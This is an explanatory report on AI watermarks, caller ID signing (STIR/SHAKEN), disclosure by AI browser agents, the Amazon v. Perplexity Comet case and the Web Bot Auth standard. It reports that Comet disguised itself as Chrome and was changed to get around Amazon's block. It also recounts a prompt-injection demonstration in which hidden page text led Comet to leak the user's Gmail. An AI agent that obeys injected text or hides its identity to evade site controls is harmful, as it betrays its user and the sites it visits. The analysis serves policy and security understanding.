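The best argument for watermarks is that most people never try to remove them. Someone who posts an AI picture for fun has no reason to look for a removal tool, and ordinary editing leaves most marks readable. Cao and colleagues tested eight watermarks from academic research against five common changes, including blurring and compression. After each change, detectors still read 90–95% of the hidden bits correctly on average, although changing the contrast or brightness wiped out one of the eight marks. Commercial systems do not always hold up as well. EBU Spotlight reports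 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, and that SynthID's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

Zhang and colleagues agree that weak watermarks are useful. They can keep AI-generated material out of training data, for example, and make cheating on assignments less convenient.

A detected mark is also much stronger evidence than a missing one. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 images are AI-made, and a detector finds a mark on half of the AI images and wrongly finds one on 0.1% of the real ones. It flags 1,000 AI images and eight real ones, so finding a mark raises the chance that an image is AI-made from 20% to 99%. Finding no mark lowers that chance only to 11%, the same as for an unlabelled video on a platform that labels half of its AI content.

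The 99% figure depends on a low rate of false alarms. In the 2026 tests, the open-source SynthID text detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. If the image detector had the same rate, it would flag 432 real images as well as the 1,000 AI ones, so a flagged image would have only a 70% chance of being AI-made.

Deliberate deception weakens both kinds of evidence. If forgers put marks on 100 of the 8,000 real images, the chance that a flagged image is AI-made falls from 99% to 90%. That chance would be lower still for photographs that a powerful person wanted to discredit, since forgers would mark those first. If the people making the 2,000 AI images kept detectable marks off 95% of them, an image with no detected mark would still have a 19% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% before anyone checked.

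## Caller ID: what happened when a self-declared identity was signed

Caller ID has the same weakness as a user-agent string, because the calling side fills in the number the recipient sees. There are good reasons to allow this. For example, a clinic whose staff call from dozens of lines may want patients to see its front desk number. Fraudsters also use it to make their calls appear to come from a bank or the police. US law prohibits this kind of spoofing, but a caller with a fake number is hard to find.

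Spoofing became a much bigger problem as calls became cheap. *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, compares past and current prices. Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the country cost at least 25 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded up to the next minute. Wholesale rates for calls to US mobiles are now below one cent a minute, and some internet phone companies bill in six-second steps. At these rates, the price of ten thousand six-second calls has fallen from at least $2,500 to less than $10.

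### How a phone company signs a call

The United States responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a system named after two sets of technical standards. When a pharmacy phones a customer, it works like this:

1. The pharmacy's phone company, the originating carrier, creates a short record containing the pharmacy's number, the carrier's own name and a letter: A, B or C.
2. The carrier signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the call, along with the location of the matching public key.
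3. The customer's carrier uses the public key to check the signature. If someone has changed the number on the way, the check fails.
4. The customer's carrier can use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The letter is the attestation level. An A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified the link. A C usually means it is passing on a call from someone it has no relationship with, such as the customer of a foreign phone company.

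The signature proves which carrier signed the record, but it can't verify the attestation letter, which is only that carrier's opinion of its customer. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) describes the attestation as resting entirely on the carrier's "word of mouth". STIR/SHAKEN therefore replaced a declaration by the caller with a declaration by the caller's phone company. Even an accurate A rating doesn't mean the caller is honest, because a fraudster can rent a real number and lie only once someone answers.

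Carriers need permission to sign calls. A carrier must first file a plan for preventing illegal calls with the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. It then applies to an administrator chosen by the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the phone industry runs. Finally, one of 11 approved companies issues the carrier a digital certificate for signing.

### From a request to a legal duty

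The FCC first asked the major carriers to adopt the system voluntarily by the end of 2019. That December, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which made it mandatory. The FCC (2020) set a deadline of 30 June 2021, but only for the parts of each network that use internet technology.

The FCC ended small carriers' extension on 30 June 2023, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. PolicyRisk's *FCC Asks Whether Caller-ID Authentication Deadlines Need Changing* (2025) gives the same date as the deadline for carriers that bring foreign calls into the country, and 31 December 2023 for other carriers in the middle of a call's route. Two hardship extensions remain, for small carriers that originate calls by satellite and for carriers that cannot get permission to sign.

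### How many calls arrive signed

Five years after the first deadline, only about half of calls reach the receiving carrier with a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, up from 42.3% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* and the highest TransNexus has recorded. TransNexus sells signing software, and its figures cover calls its customers received from other carriers.

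The average combines very different signing rates at large and small carriers. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for carriers, reports that the seven largest US carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange. Among smaller carriers, the figure is about 20%.

Calls signed at a higher level were less likely to be robocalls. In TransNexus' August data, 1.6% of A-level calls were robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-level and 7.8% of C-level calls. But A-level calls were so common that they still made up about 39% of the signed robocalls whose level can be worked out from these figures. If TransNexus' overall robocall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls, at least 43% of all robocalls arrived signed.

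### Whether the bad calls stopped

The number of robocalls has not fallen much. The total in YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) works out to about 12 per person that month. The FCC (2025) cites an earlier YouMail figure of 14.2 a month for the first part of 2025. That might be a modest decline, but one month is too little data to establish a trend. YouMail also sells call blocking, and its count includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders.

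Complaints to the FCC give a more encouraging picture of spoofing itself. One complaint can appear in several columns of this table.

| Year | Deceptive caller ID | Robocalls and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
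| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about deceptive caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, while the other two kinds fell by 28% and 25%. In 2024, spoofing complaints kept falling even though the others rose. One would expect this if signing made spoofing harder without making scams less profitable, but it is far from proof, because people often cannot tell whether a number is fake and carriers were also blocking more calls over the same period.

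The FCC's own 2022 review found the technology effective at authenticating calls when carriers applied it correctly, according to Mintz's *Commission Submits Stir/Shaken Report to Congress, Finds the Technology Effective*. As INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups for phone companies, point out, the FCC chose to judge the system by how well it authenticated caller ID, so a correctly signed scam call counts as a success.

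### Bad calls with good letters

Several organisations have measured how often bad calls carry a good attestation. The first two figures below come from filings cited in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes stricter rules.

| Who produced the figure | Calls counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls that spoofed 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half had an A or B |
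| Numeracle | Illegal calls | 48% had an A |
| TNS, first half of 2026 | Confirmed spoofed calls | 17% had an A |
| TransNexus, August 2026 | All calls signed by the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls | 71% had an A |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The bankers included B-level calls, for example, and TransNexus counted every call from the ten carriers, including legitimate ones. Numeracle, TNS and TransNexus also sell services that customers are more likely to buy if they worry about attestation. Still, all four figures are far too high for anyone to treat an A as a sign that a call is safe.

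Many of these A's may be accurate. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, traces suspicious calls. According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, only about 75 of the group's traces that year involved a spoofed number with an A. The group ran 5,014 traces in 2024, so if the 2025 total was similar, these were under 2%. Scammers seem to have found that they often don't need to spoof numbers. The FCC (2025) reports that they get around signing by using internet phone companies that have access to real numbers.

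Others use SIM boxes, which place calls through many ordinary mobile accounts. A call from a SIM box can show the real number of one of those accounts, so the mobile carrier could give it an A attestation without breaking any rule.

### Carriers that vouch for bad customers

Some A-level attestations are wrong. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent voters robocalls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who was not involved. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of the calls with an A-level attestation, relying only on its customer's certification of its own right to use the numbers.

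Carriers have a financial reason to be this trusting. Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A carrier that checks customers carefully may also lose them to a less careful competitor. The technical standard makes leniency easy by letting each carrier decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number.

The worst offenders are fairly easy to identify. ZipDX, a conferencing company that monitors robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Other carriers can refuse their traffic, but often keep accepting it. A consumer group told the FCC that companies continued to carry scam calls from the provider SK Teleco after being informed of its role through repeated traces.

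STI-GA can withdraw a carrier's permission to sign, but it has mostly done so for administrative reasons. STI-GA (2026) reports that 99 carriers lost permission in 2025 for not paying their fees and 99 for not supplying revenue data. Sixty of these later got it back. Only seven lost it because the FCC had deleted their database filings. According to the FCC, STI-GA had never permanently removed a carrier on its own initiative for signing calls improperly. STI-GA says carriers facing such complaints corrected the problem, but the FCC suspects that STI-GA is "too forgiving".

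A carrier that loses its reputation is cheap to replace. The smallest signers pay STI-GA $450 a year, and in 2025 at least 30 new companies appeared in traces in an average month. Signing made it harder to fake a phone number, so some fraudsters began posing as established phone companies. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) found impostors doing this, sometimes with lookalike web addresses, probably to get past other carriers' checks.

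### Lost signatures and uninformative screens

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. If a call crosses even one older link, the signature is lost, even if the first and last carriers both handled the call correctly. Calls that the Industry Traceback Group traced in 2024 passed through an average of 4.9 hops. If each of five hops had a 10% chance of using an older link, only about 59% of signatures would reach the last carrier.

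This also gives dishonest carriers a way to hide. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some signers deliberately route calls over older links so that nobody can see who signed them. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) discusses sending the signed record separately over the internet while the call takes the old route. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes sending a challenge that the real caller must answer, instead of relying on what carriers say.

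People who receive calls see very little of this. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the system can help reveal a spoofed number but does not identify the caller. Carriers may choose to mark calls that have an A, and the FCC has proposed requiring those that do to show the caller's verified name as well. TNS objected that the FCC should fix the attestations first, which seems right because showing a tick beside a scammer's number would be worse than showing none.

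### What signing achieved

The clearest benefit of signing is in tracing calls. The Industry Traceback Group starts with the carrier whose customer received a suspicious call, then asks each company in turn who handed it the call until it reaches the origin. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain. They can now use a surviving signature to go straight to a company that vouched for the call.

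In 2024 the group identified a signer in 70% of its traces, and the signer was the originating carrier in 55%. In 2025, the originating carrier had signed in 65%. In the other cases, the signature may lead to a middleman who never knew the caller. STI-GA says that signatures make tracing faster but gives no timings. Some of the speedup is due to an FCC rule that since January 2024 has required carriers to answer trace requests within 24 hours.

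Tracing often has consequences for the caller. In 69% of completed traces in 2024, the originating carrier warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. Fines have been less effective. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and reached a settlement with Lingo, but the US government collected no penalties in 2024 under the main robocall and spoofing law. By December, the FCC had referred Kramer's unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

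The FCC can also cut a carrier off from the network by deleting its entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, since other carriers are not allowed to accept calls directly from an unlisted company. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay listed. Removal is a much stronger threat than a bad attestation, but it is hard to make permanent. STI-GA found that some companies quickly filed again after removal and others may have had a second filing under an affiliate's name.

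### The cost of better vouching

In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules on what a carrier must check before giving a call an A attestation, what it must find out about other carriers before taking their calls, and how STI-GA should permanently remove carriers that break the rules. In a related proposal, the FCC is considering whether to make carriers collect a name, address, government ID number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer.

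Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, reports that 16 groups objected to the plan on privacy grounds. The plan would make it much harder to get a phone anonymously, which matters to people such as journalists' sources and stalking victims. EFF had raised a similar objection to California's bot bill.

The FCC could limit the ID requirement to customers who place calls in bulk. That would cover the typical robocaller and spare almost everyone else, but it would miss SIM boxes, which spread their calls across accounts that look like ordinary people's.

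## What AI agents disclose today

Browser agents are AI systems that operate a web browser for a user by clicking, typing and buying. They can be hard for websites to detect because some work inside the user's own browser and accounts, where their visits may look the same as the user's.

### How a browser agent reaches a site

If someone asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to reorder cat food from Amazon, it would use a browser on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The agent signs its requests, so Amazon could check that they came from it.

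Perplexity's Comet works on the user's own computer. It has three parts: an ordinary browser, an AI feature called the Assistant inside that browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describe how they work together. The cat food order would go roughly like this:

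1. The user's browser loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's model chooses the next step, such as clicking a button, and sends it back.
4. The browser clicks the button and sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon. Amazon recognises a logged-in customer by a cookie, which is the same whether the customer or Perplexity's Assistant clicks. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, points out that an agent needs to share the user's logged-in access to buy things as the user.

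Comet uses Chrome's user-agent string and the user's own internet connection, so a site can't detect it with the IP address check that exposes a fake Googlebot. The site has to look for subtler signs, such as how quickly one click follows another.

### What 30 agents disclosed at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. They used language models to find 95 candidates, then kept those that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. Each agent had to pursue a broad goal through several steps with little supervision, make changes outside the chat window, and handle many kinds of task. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. It needed either a large following or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety agreements. The final list contained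 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
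|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) or methods of web access | 16 |
| Published a stable user-agent string and address ranges | 7 |
| Used a Chrome-like string and a home or local address | 6 |
| Stated that its crawlers obey robots.txt | 6 |
| Could watermark the media it generates | 3 |
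| Signed its web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Staufer and colleagues conclude from the first row that most agents do not disclose their AI nature to users or third parties by default. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because an agent could identify itself without its developer documenting this. Disclosure also matters less for users, since someone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is an AI. People who receive an agent's emails or run the sites it visits have less evidence that they are dealing with an AI, and the business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell them.

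The documentation for at least 17 of the 30 agents lacked the details a site would need to recognise them, and these agents didn't openly imitate Chrome either. Some developers treat disguise as a selling point. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The researchers also looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For the five browser agents, 24 of 40 entries were empty. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only agent with information of all eight kinds. The total of 135 probably makes developers look a little more secretive than they are, because one of the eight kinds is known security incidents, and an empty entry there may mean there were none.

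These gaps would make an agent identifying itself truthfully less useful. If Comet had identified itself to a shop in 2025, the shop could have looked it up and found no safety evaluation or outside testing of the agent.

Some practices have changed since the cutoff. Site owners can now look for Google-Agent by name. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Amazon began requiring automated software that works with its seller services to identify itself.

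### Amazon asks Comet to identify itself

Amazon and Perplexity first clashed over automated shopping in November 2024, before Comet existed. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity (Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*), Perplexity had been placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

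Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. Ropes & Gray report that Amazon had already told Perplexity it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. In early August, Amazon noticed Comet shopping there while identifying itself as Chrome and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet designed to get around the block.

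The 24-hour figure comes from Amazon, and the letter gives no technical details. If the figure is right, Perplexity's browser kept visiting under Chrome's name after a block, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity's crawler of doing that same month.

Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October. Amazon sent Kaba's letter on 31 October and sued four days later. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint, which accuses Perplexity of a trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick".

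Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon said it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's. Amazon had recognised Comet well enough to block it in August, so it probably meant that Comet was hard to recognise reliably after Perplexity changed the software.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A company that sues under the act generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon counted the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet as part of its losses.

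On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. Her preliminary injunction also required Perplexity to destroy the customer data the agents had collected. According to PPC Land, Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

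That distinction came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a service that collected people's Facebook information with their consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the service to stop.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it pending Perplexity's appeal (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

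### What the Ninth Circuit decided

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one accessing the site, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer.

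Educated Guesswork gives a good answer to this, which is that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer so the Assistant would keep working without the connection. Amazon would presumably object to that just as much.

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The user's browser had sent all the requests, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which means a person or an organisation, and the panel considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it was. The panel reached the same result under California's computer-access law.

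It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser. It said an injunction would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The panel concluded that Perplexity probably wasn't accessing Amazon's computers. That made it irrelevant under this law whether Perplexity had permission or had hidden what Comet was, so the panel did not decide whether an agent may call itself Chrome.

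According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the panel limited its decision to "access" under the anti-hacking law, on the facts before it. The panel said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. It also judged only how likely Amazon was to win, so the trial court still has to decide the case.

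On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the panel's decision in place on 10 September.

### What the ruling leaves open

Ropes & Gray advise developers that they run less risk under the anti-hacking law if their agent contacts sites from the user's device rather than from the developer's own servers. This gives developers a legal reason to choose the design that sites find hardest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, the only agent in the 2025 index that signed its requests, runs on OpenAI's servers and so may have less legal protection.

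The two designs could also become hard to distinguish. Educated Guesswork notes that a company could send its own commands through a user's browser, whether or not the user had asked for anything. The requests would still come from the user's computer, but it would be hard to argue that the user was in charge.

Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, which require agents to identify themselves. Contract claims have worked before. The data company hiQ won a ruling against LinkedIn under anti-hacking law in 2022, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

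But the panel referred specifically to Amazon's terms for its users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Comet's users. Amazon may not want to sue its customers, though it could threaten to close their accounts.

### Why a shop wants to know

Amazon's strongest argument is about security. A language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so it can mistake text on the page for the user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a page, a technique called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page and a hidden command led it to reveal email in the user's Gmail account to the attacker. On Amazon, a dishonest seller could hide a command in a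 product photo telling agents to buy that product.

Knowing the agent's name wouldn't stop such an attack, because a hijacked Comet would still identify itself as Comet. But a shop that knew an agent was placing an order could ask the customer to confirm it. That confirmation would be useful with Comet, which Staufer and colleagues say continues without approval once the user has started a task. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout.

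Educated Guesswork doubts that security explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have exploitable flaws and credit card fraud is already common. That is a fair point about Amazon's motives, but it is less convincing as a reason to withhold the information, especially if prompt injection turns out to be cheaper than other kinds of fraud.

Advertising gives Amazon another reason to want agents to identify themselves. Advertisers want to reach people, and an agent that looks human makes the audience harder to count. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from adverts in the third quarter of 2025, and PPC Land reports that Amazon has to spend money filtering out visits by software.

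Amazon's complaints about service are weaker. Kaba argues that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. But customers choose to shop on Amazon with Comet and can stop if they don't like the results.

Amazon also compares Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Comet less well than Perplexity's 2024 service, because Comet's users buy directly from Amazon, while the 2024 service ordered through Perplexity's own accounts.

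### Why Perplexity and its supporters object

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site in a browser (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)). The argument, also made about pages fetched at a user's request, is that a site has no more right to approve people's agents than to approve their browsers.

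EFF, Mozilla and others warned that Amazon's reading of the law would let sites forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. In 2020, Facebook threatened the makers of a small browser that let people customise how Facebook looked. Mozilla has an interest in the outcome because it makes a browser, but the risk to other software seems real.

Comet uses Chrome's user-agent string, as the browsers Vivaldi and Brave do much of the time. Their use of it hides only which browser a person is using, while Comet's also hides that software is doing the shopping.

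People also use Comet by hand, so labelling every visit "Comet" would reveal more than Amazon says it needs. A label that appeared only while the Assistant was acting would be more precise. Amazon said in its complaint that other AI browsers already distinguish such requests, but the six agents with Chrome-like strings in the 2025 index suggest that many do not.

The most persuasive objection to disclosure is that a shop can use an agent's name to exclude a competitor. Amazon's own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while Perplexity's Comet can compare prices across shops and ignore sponsored results. EFF cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison services cost US consumers $7.3 billion a year. Amazon had also repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet, so Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block Comet if it identified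 itself honestly.

Requiring software to identify itself could also interfere with research. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with two other groups, argues that journalists and researchers need automated tools to investigate large platforms. EFF's example is a ProPublica investigation that used software posing as an ordinary customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the software had been required to identify itself, Amazon could have shown it different results.

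A rule could meet some of both sides' concerns by requiring agents to identify themselves when they buy something and prohibiting a dominant shop from refusing them without a genuine security reason. Researchers who only look at prices could remain anonymous, and companies like Perplexity would risk less by disclosing their agents. Deciding which security reasons are genuine would be hard, because nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection and Amazon could cite that risk against almost any rival's agent.

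## Signed identities for agents: what they prove and who would use them

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets a bot or AI agent sign its web requests, so a site doesn't have to trust the name in the user-agent string. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. It resembles the STIR/SHAKEN system for phone calls, in which phone companies vouch for callers, except that an agent's operator can sign for itself.

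### How an agent signs a request

The operator first makes a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed address on its own website. Suppose the owner of agent.example runs an agent that shops for cat food. Slightly simplified, one of the agent's requests would look like this:

```
GET /cat-food
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome
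Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796083200; expires=1796083260;
  keyid="ba3e64"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k9Xv2...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the location of the public key. The Signature-Input line lists what the signature covers, which here is the shop's domain ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line. It also gives the signature's start and expiry times, in seconds since 1970. The last line is the signature, a code that only someone with the private key can compute. The shop's server fetches the key directory from agent.example, finds the key that matches the keyid, and checks the signature. It can then save the key for later requests.

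The agent in this example still calls itself Chrome. The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on Chrome's software might use that name so that pages display properly. A signature lets it do so and still identify itself to the site.

The signature covers the shop's domain, so nobody can copy it from this request and use it at another shop. But it doesn't cover the page's address or the contents of an order, so anyone who got hold of the request could reuse the signature at the same shop, for any page or order, until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare doesn't check whether someone has used a signature before. An agent can also sign the page's address and a hash of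 the order, which seems sensible when it is spending money.

### Who signs and who checks

The standard is still unfinished. An IETF working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, although the group's charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, had set April 2026 as the date for submitting finished specifications. Part of the delay may come from disagreement about what the standard is for. At a November 2025 meeting, three participants objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem first, according to the minutes (IETF 2025).

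Companies started using the protocol anyway. OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests. Rijo reports that Amazon does the same for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running other companies' agents, and that Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the protocol. Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites that use its network, but an agent's operator must register its key directory with Cloudflare before its traffic counts as verified. The cloud browser company Browserbase compares its signed identity to a passport and admits that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

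Google, more cautiously, tells site owners in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* that it signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and that they should keep checking network addresses as well. For now, an unsigned visitor that calls itself Google-Agent could be an impostor or the real agent. If Google signed every request, a site could reject any such visitor.

### What a valid signature proves

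A valid signature proves that the request was signed by someone who holds the private key matching a public key published at a particular web address. This is better than checking the network address, because an impostor can rent a machine on the cloud network that ChatGPT-User uses, but that doesn't give them OpenAI's private key.

Someone who stole the key could still sign as the operator. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their saved copies. With the settings in the draft's sample directory, this could take a day.

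An impostor could also register a lookalike domain and sign correctly with its own keys. Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature does not show that the address belongs to "the same party everyone knows about". Impostors have already used lookalike web addresses to pose as phone companies. Each site therefore needs its own list of trusted addresses or has to rely on someone else's.

A site that checks signatures carelessly could also let in impostors. Suppose an attacker first visits the shop as attacker.example, and the shop saves the attacker's key. The attacker then signs a second request with that key but names agent.example in the Signature-Agent line. If the shop looks up keys by keyid alone, it will find the saved key, verify the signature and conclude that the request came from agent.example. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each key by both its keyid and the address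 that published it.

Even a perfect signature doesn't show what the agent will do with a page. The working group's charter excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking their reputations. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card stating their identity, purpose and expected number of requests. That could be convenient, but sites would still have no way to check the stated purpose.

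The signature doesn't identify the user either. Rijo reports that Amazon signs AgentCore's browser traffic with one key for the whole service, although it plans to add keys for individual customers. Until then, a site can tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not whose agent sent it. In *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 Cloudflare announcement, Lee and Becker propose that platforms name the customer in a line such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`. The site would then rely on the platform's word, much as people receiving phone calls rely on a carrier's judgment of its customer.

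A site cannot tell from a missing signature whether a person or a program sent the request. Meunier and Major state this, and the charter excludes techniques for telling unsigned bots from people. Web Bot Auth therefore helps against impersonation but not directly against disguise, because an operator that doesn't want a site to recognise its agent can leave out the three signature lines.

### When signing gets an agent blocked

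Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation given before the IETF chartered the group, makes the optimistic case for signing. It describes agents as "guilty by association", because abuse-detection systems treat automation as a warning sign. Sites want customers, including those who send an agent, so both sides should benefit if honest agents can identify themselves. This is plausible for a shop, which earns money from an order whether a person or an agent places it, but less so for a publisher that depends on people seeing adverts.

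Cloudflare's 2026 rules follow that distinction. Lee and Becker divide AI traffic into three main categories and place a bot that does several things in several of them.

| Category | What the bot does | Default for new sites, on pages with adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Builds an index to answer later questions | Allowed |
| Agent | Acts for a person, usually in real time | Blocked |
| Training | Collects text to train or fine-tune a model | Blocked |

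The defaults, which owners can change, apply to domains that join Cloudflare from 15 September 2026. The Agent category covers browser agents and user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. Lee and Becker reason that an advert shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

The same announcement made Cloudflare's "Verified" status less valuable. To get it, an operator must represent its bot honestly and not abuse the access it receives. Verified bots used to get in by default, but now they get in only if the site allows their category. Lee and Becker want honesty to earn a bot "more access, not less". Under the new default, however, an agent that identifies itself can't open a page with adverts, but one that passes for a person can.

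Large companies have more bargaining power than new ones. Cloudflare had planned to block Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and training, on sites that block AI training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company abandoned this plan and now turns those training blocks into a robots.txt rule. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, but fewer than 1% block search, so most owners evidently want to stay in search results. Google can say openly what its crawler does because few sites are willing to block it, but a new agent company can't count on the same treatment.

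Cloudflare can also punish dishonesty by withdrawing Verified status, as it did with Perplexity in 2025. Since more than 20% of web domains use its network, Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth". *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, October 2026) announced that the company would continuously check whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. These checks address a weakness of signatures, which identify a visitor but don't show whether it behaves well. But Cloudflare can't withdraw Verified status from a company that never had it, and it has to trace a disguised visit to a company before it can punish anyone.

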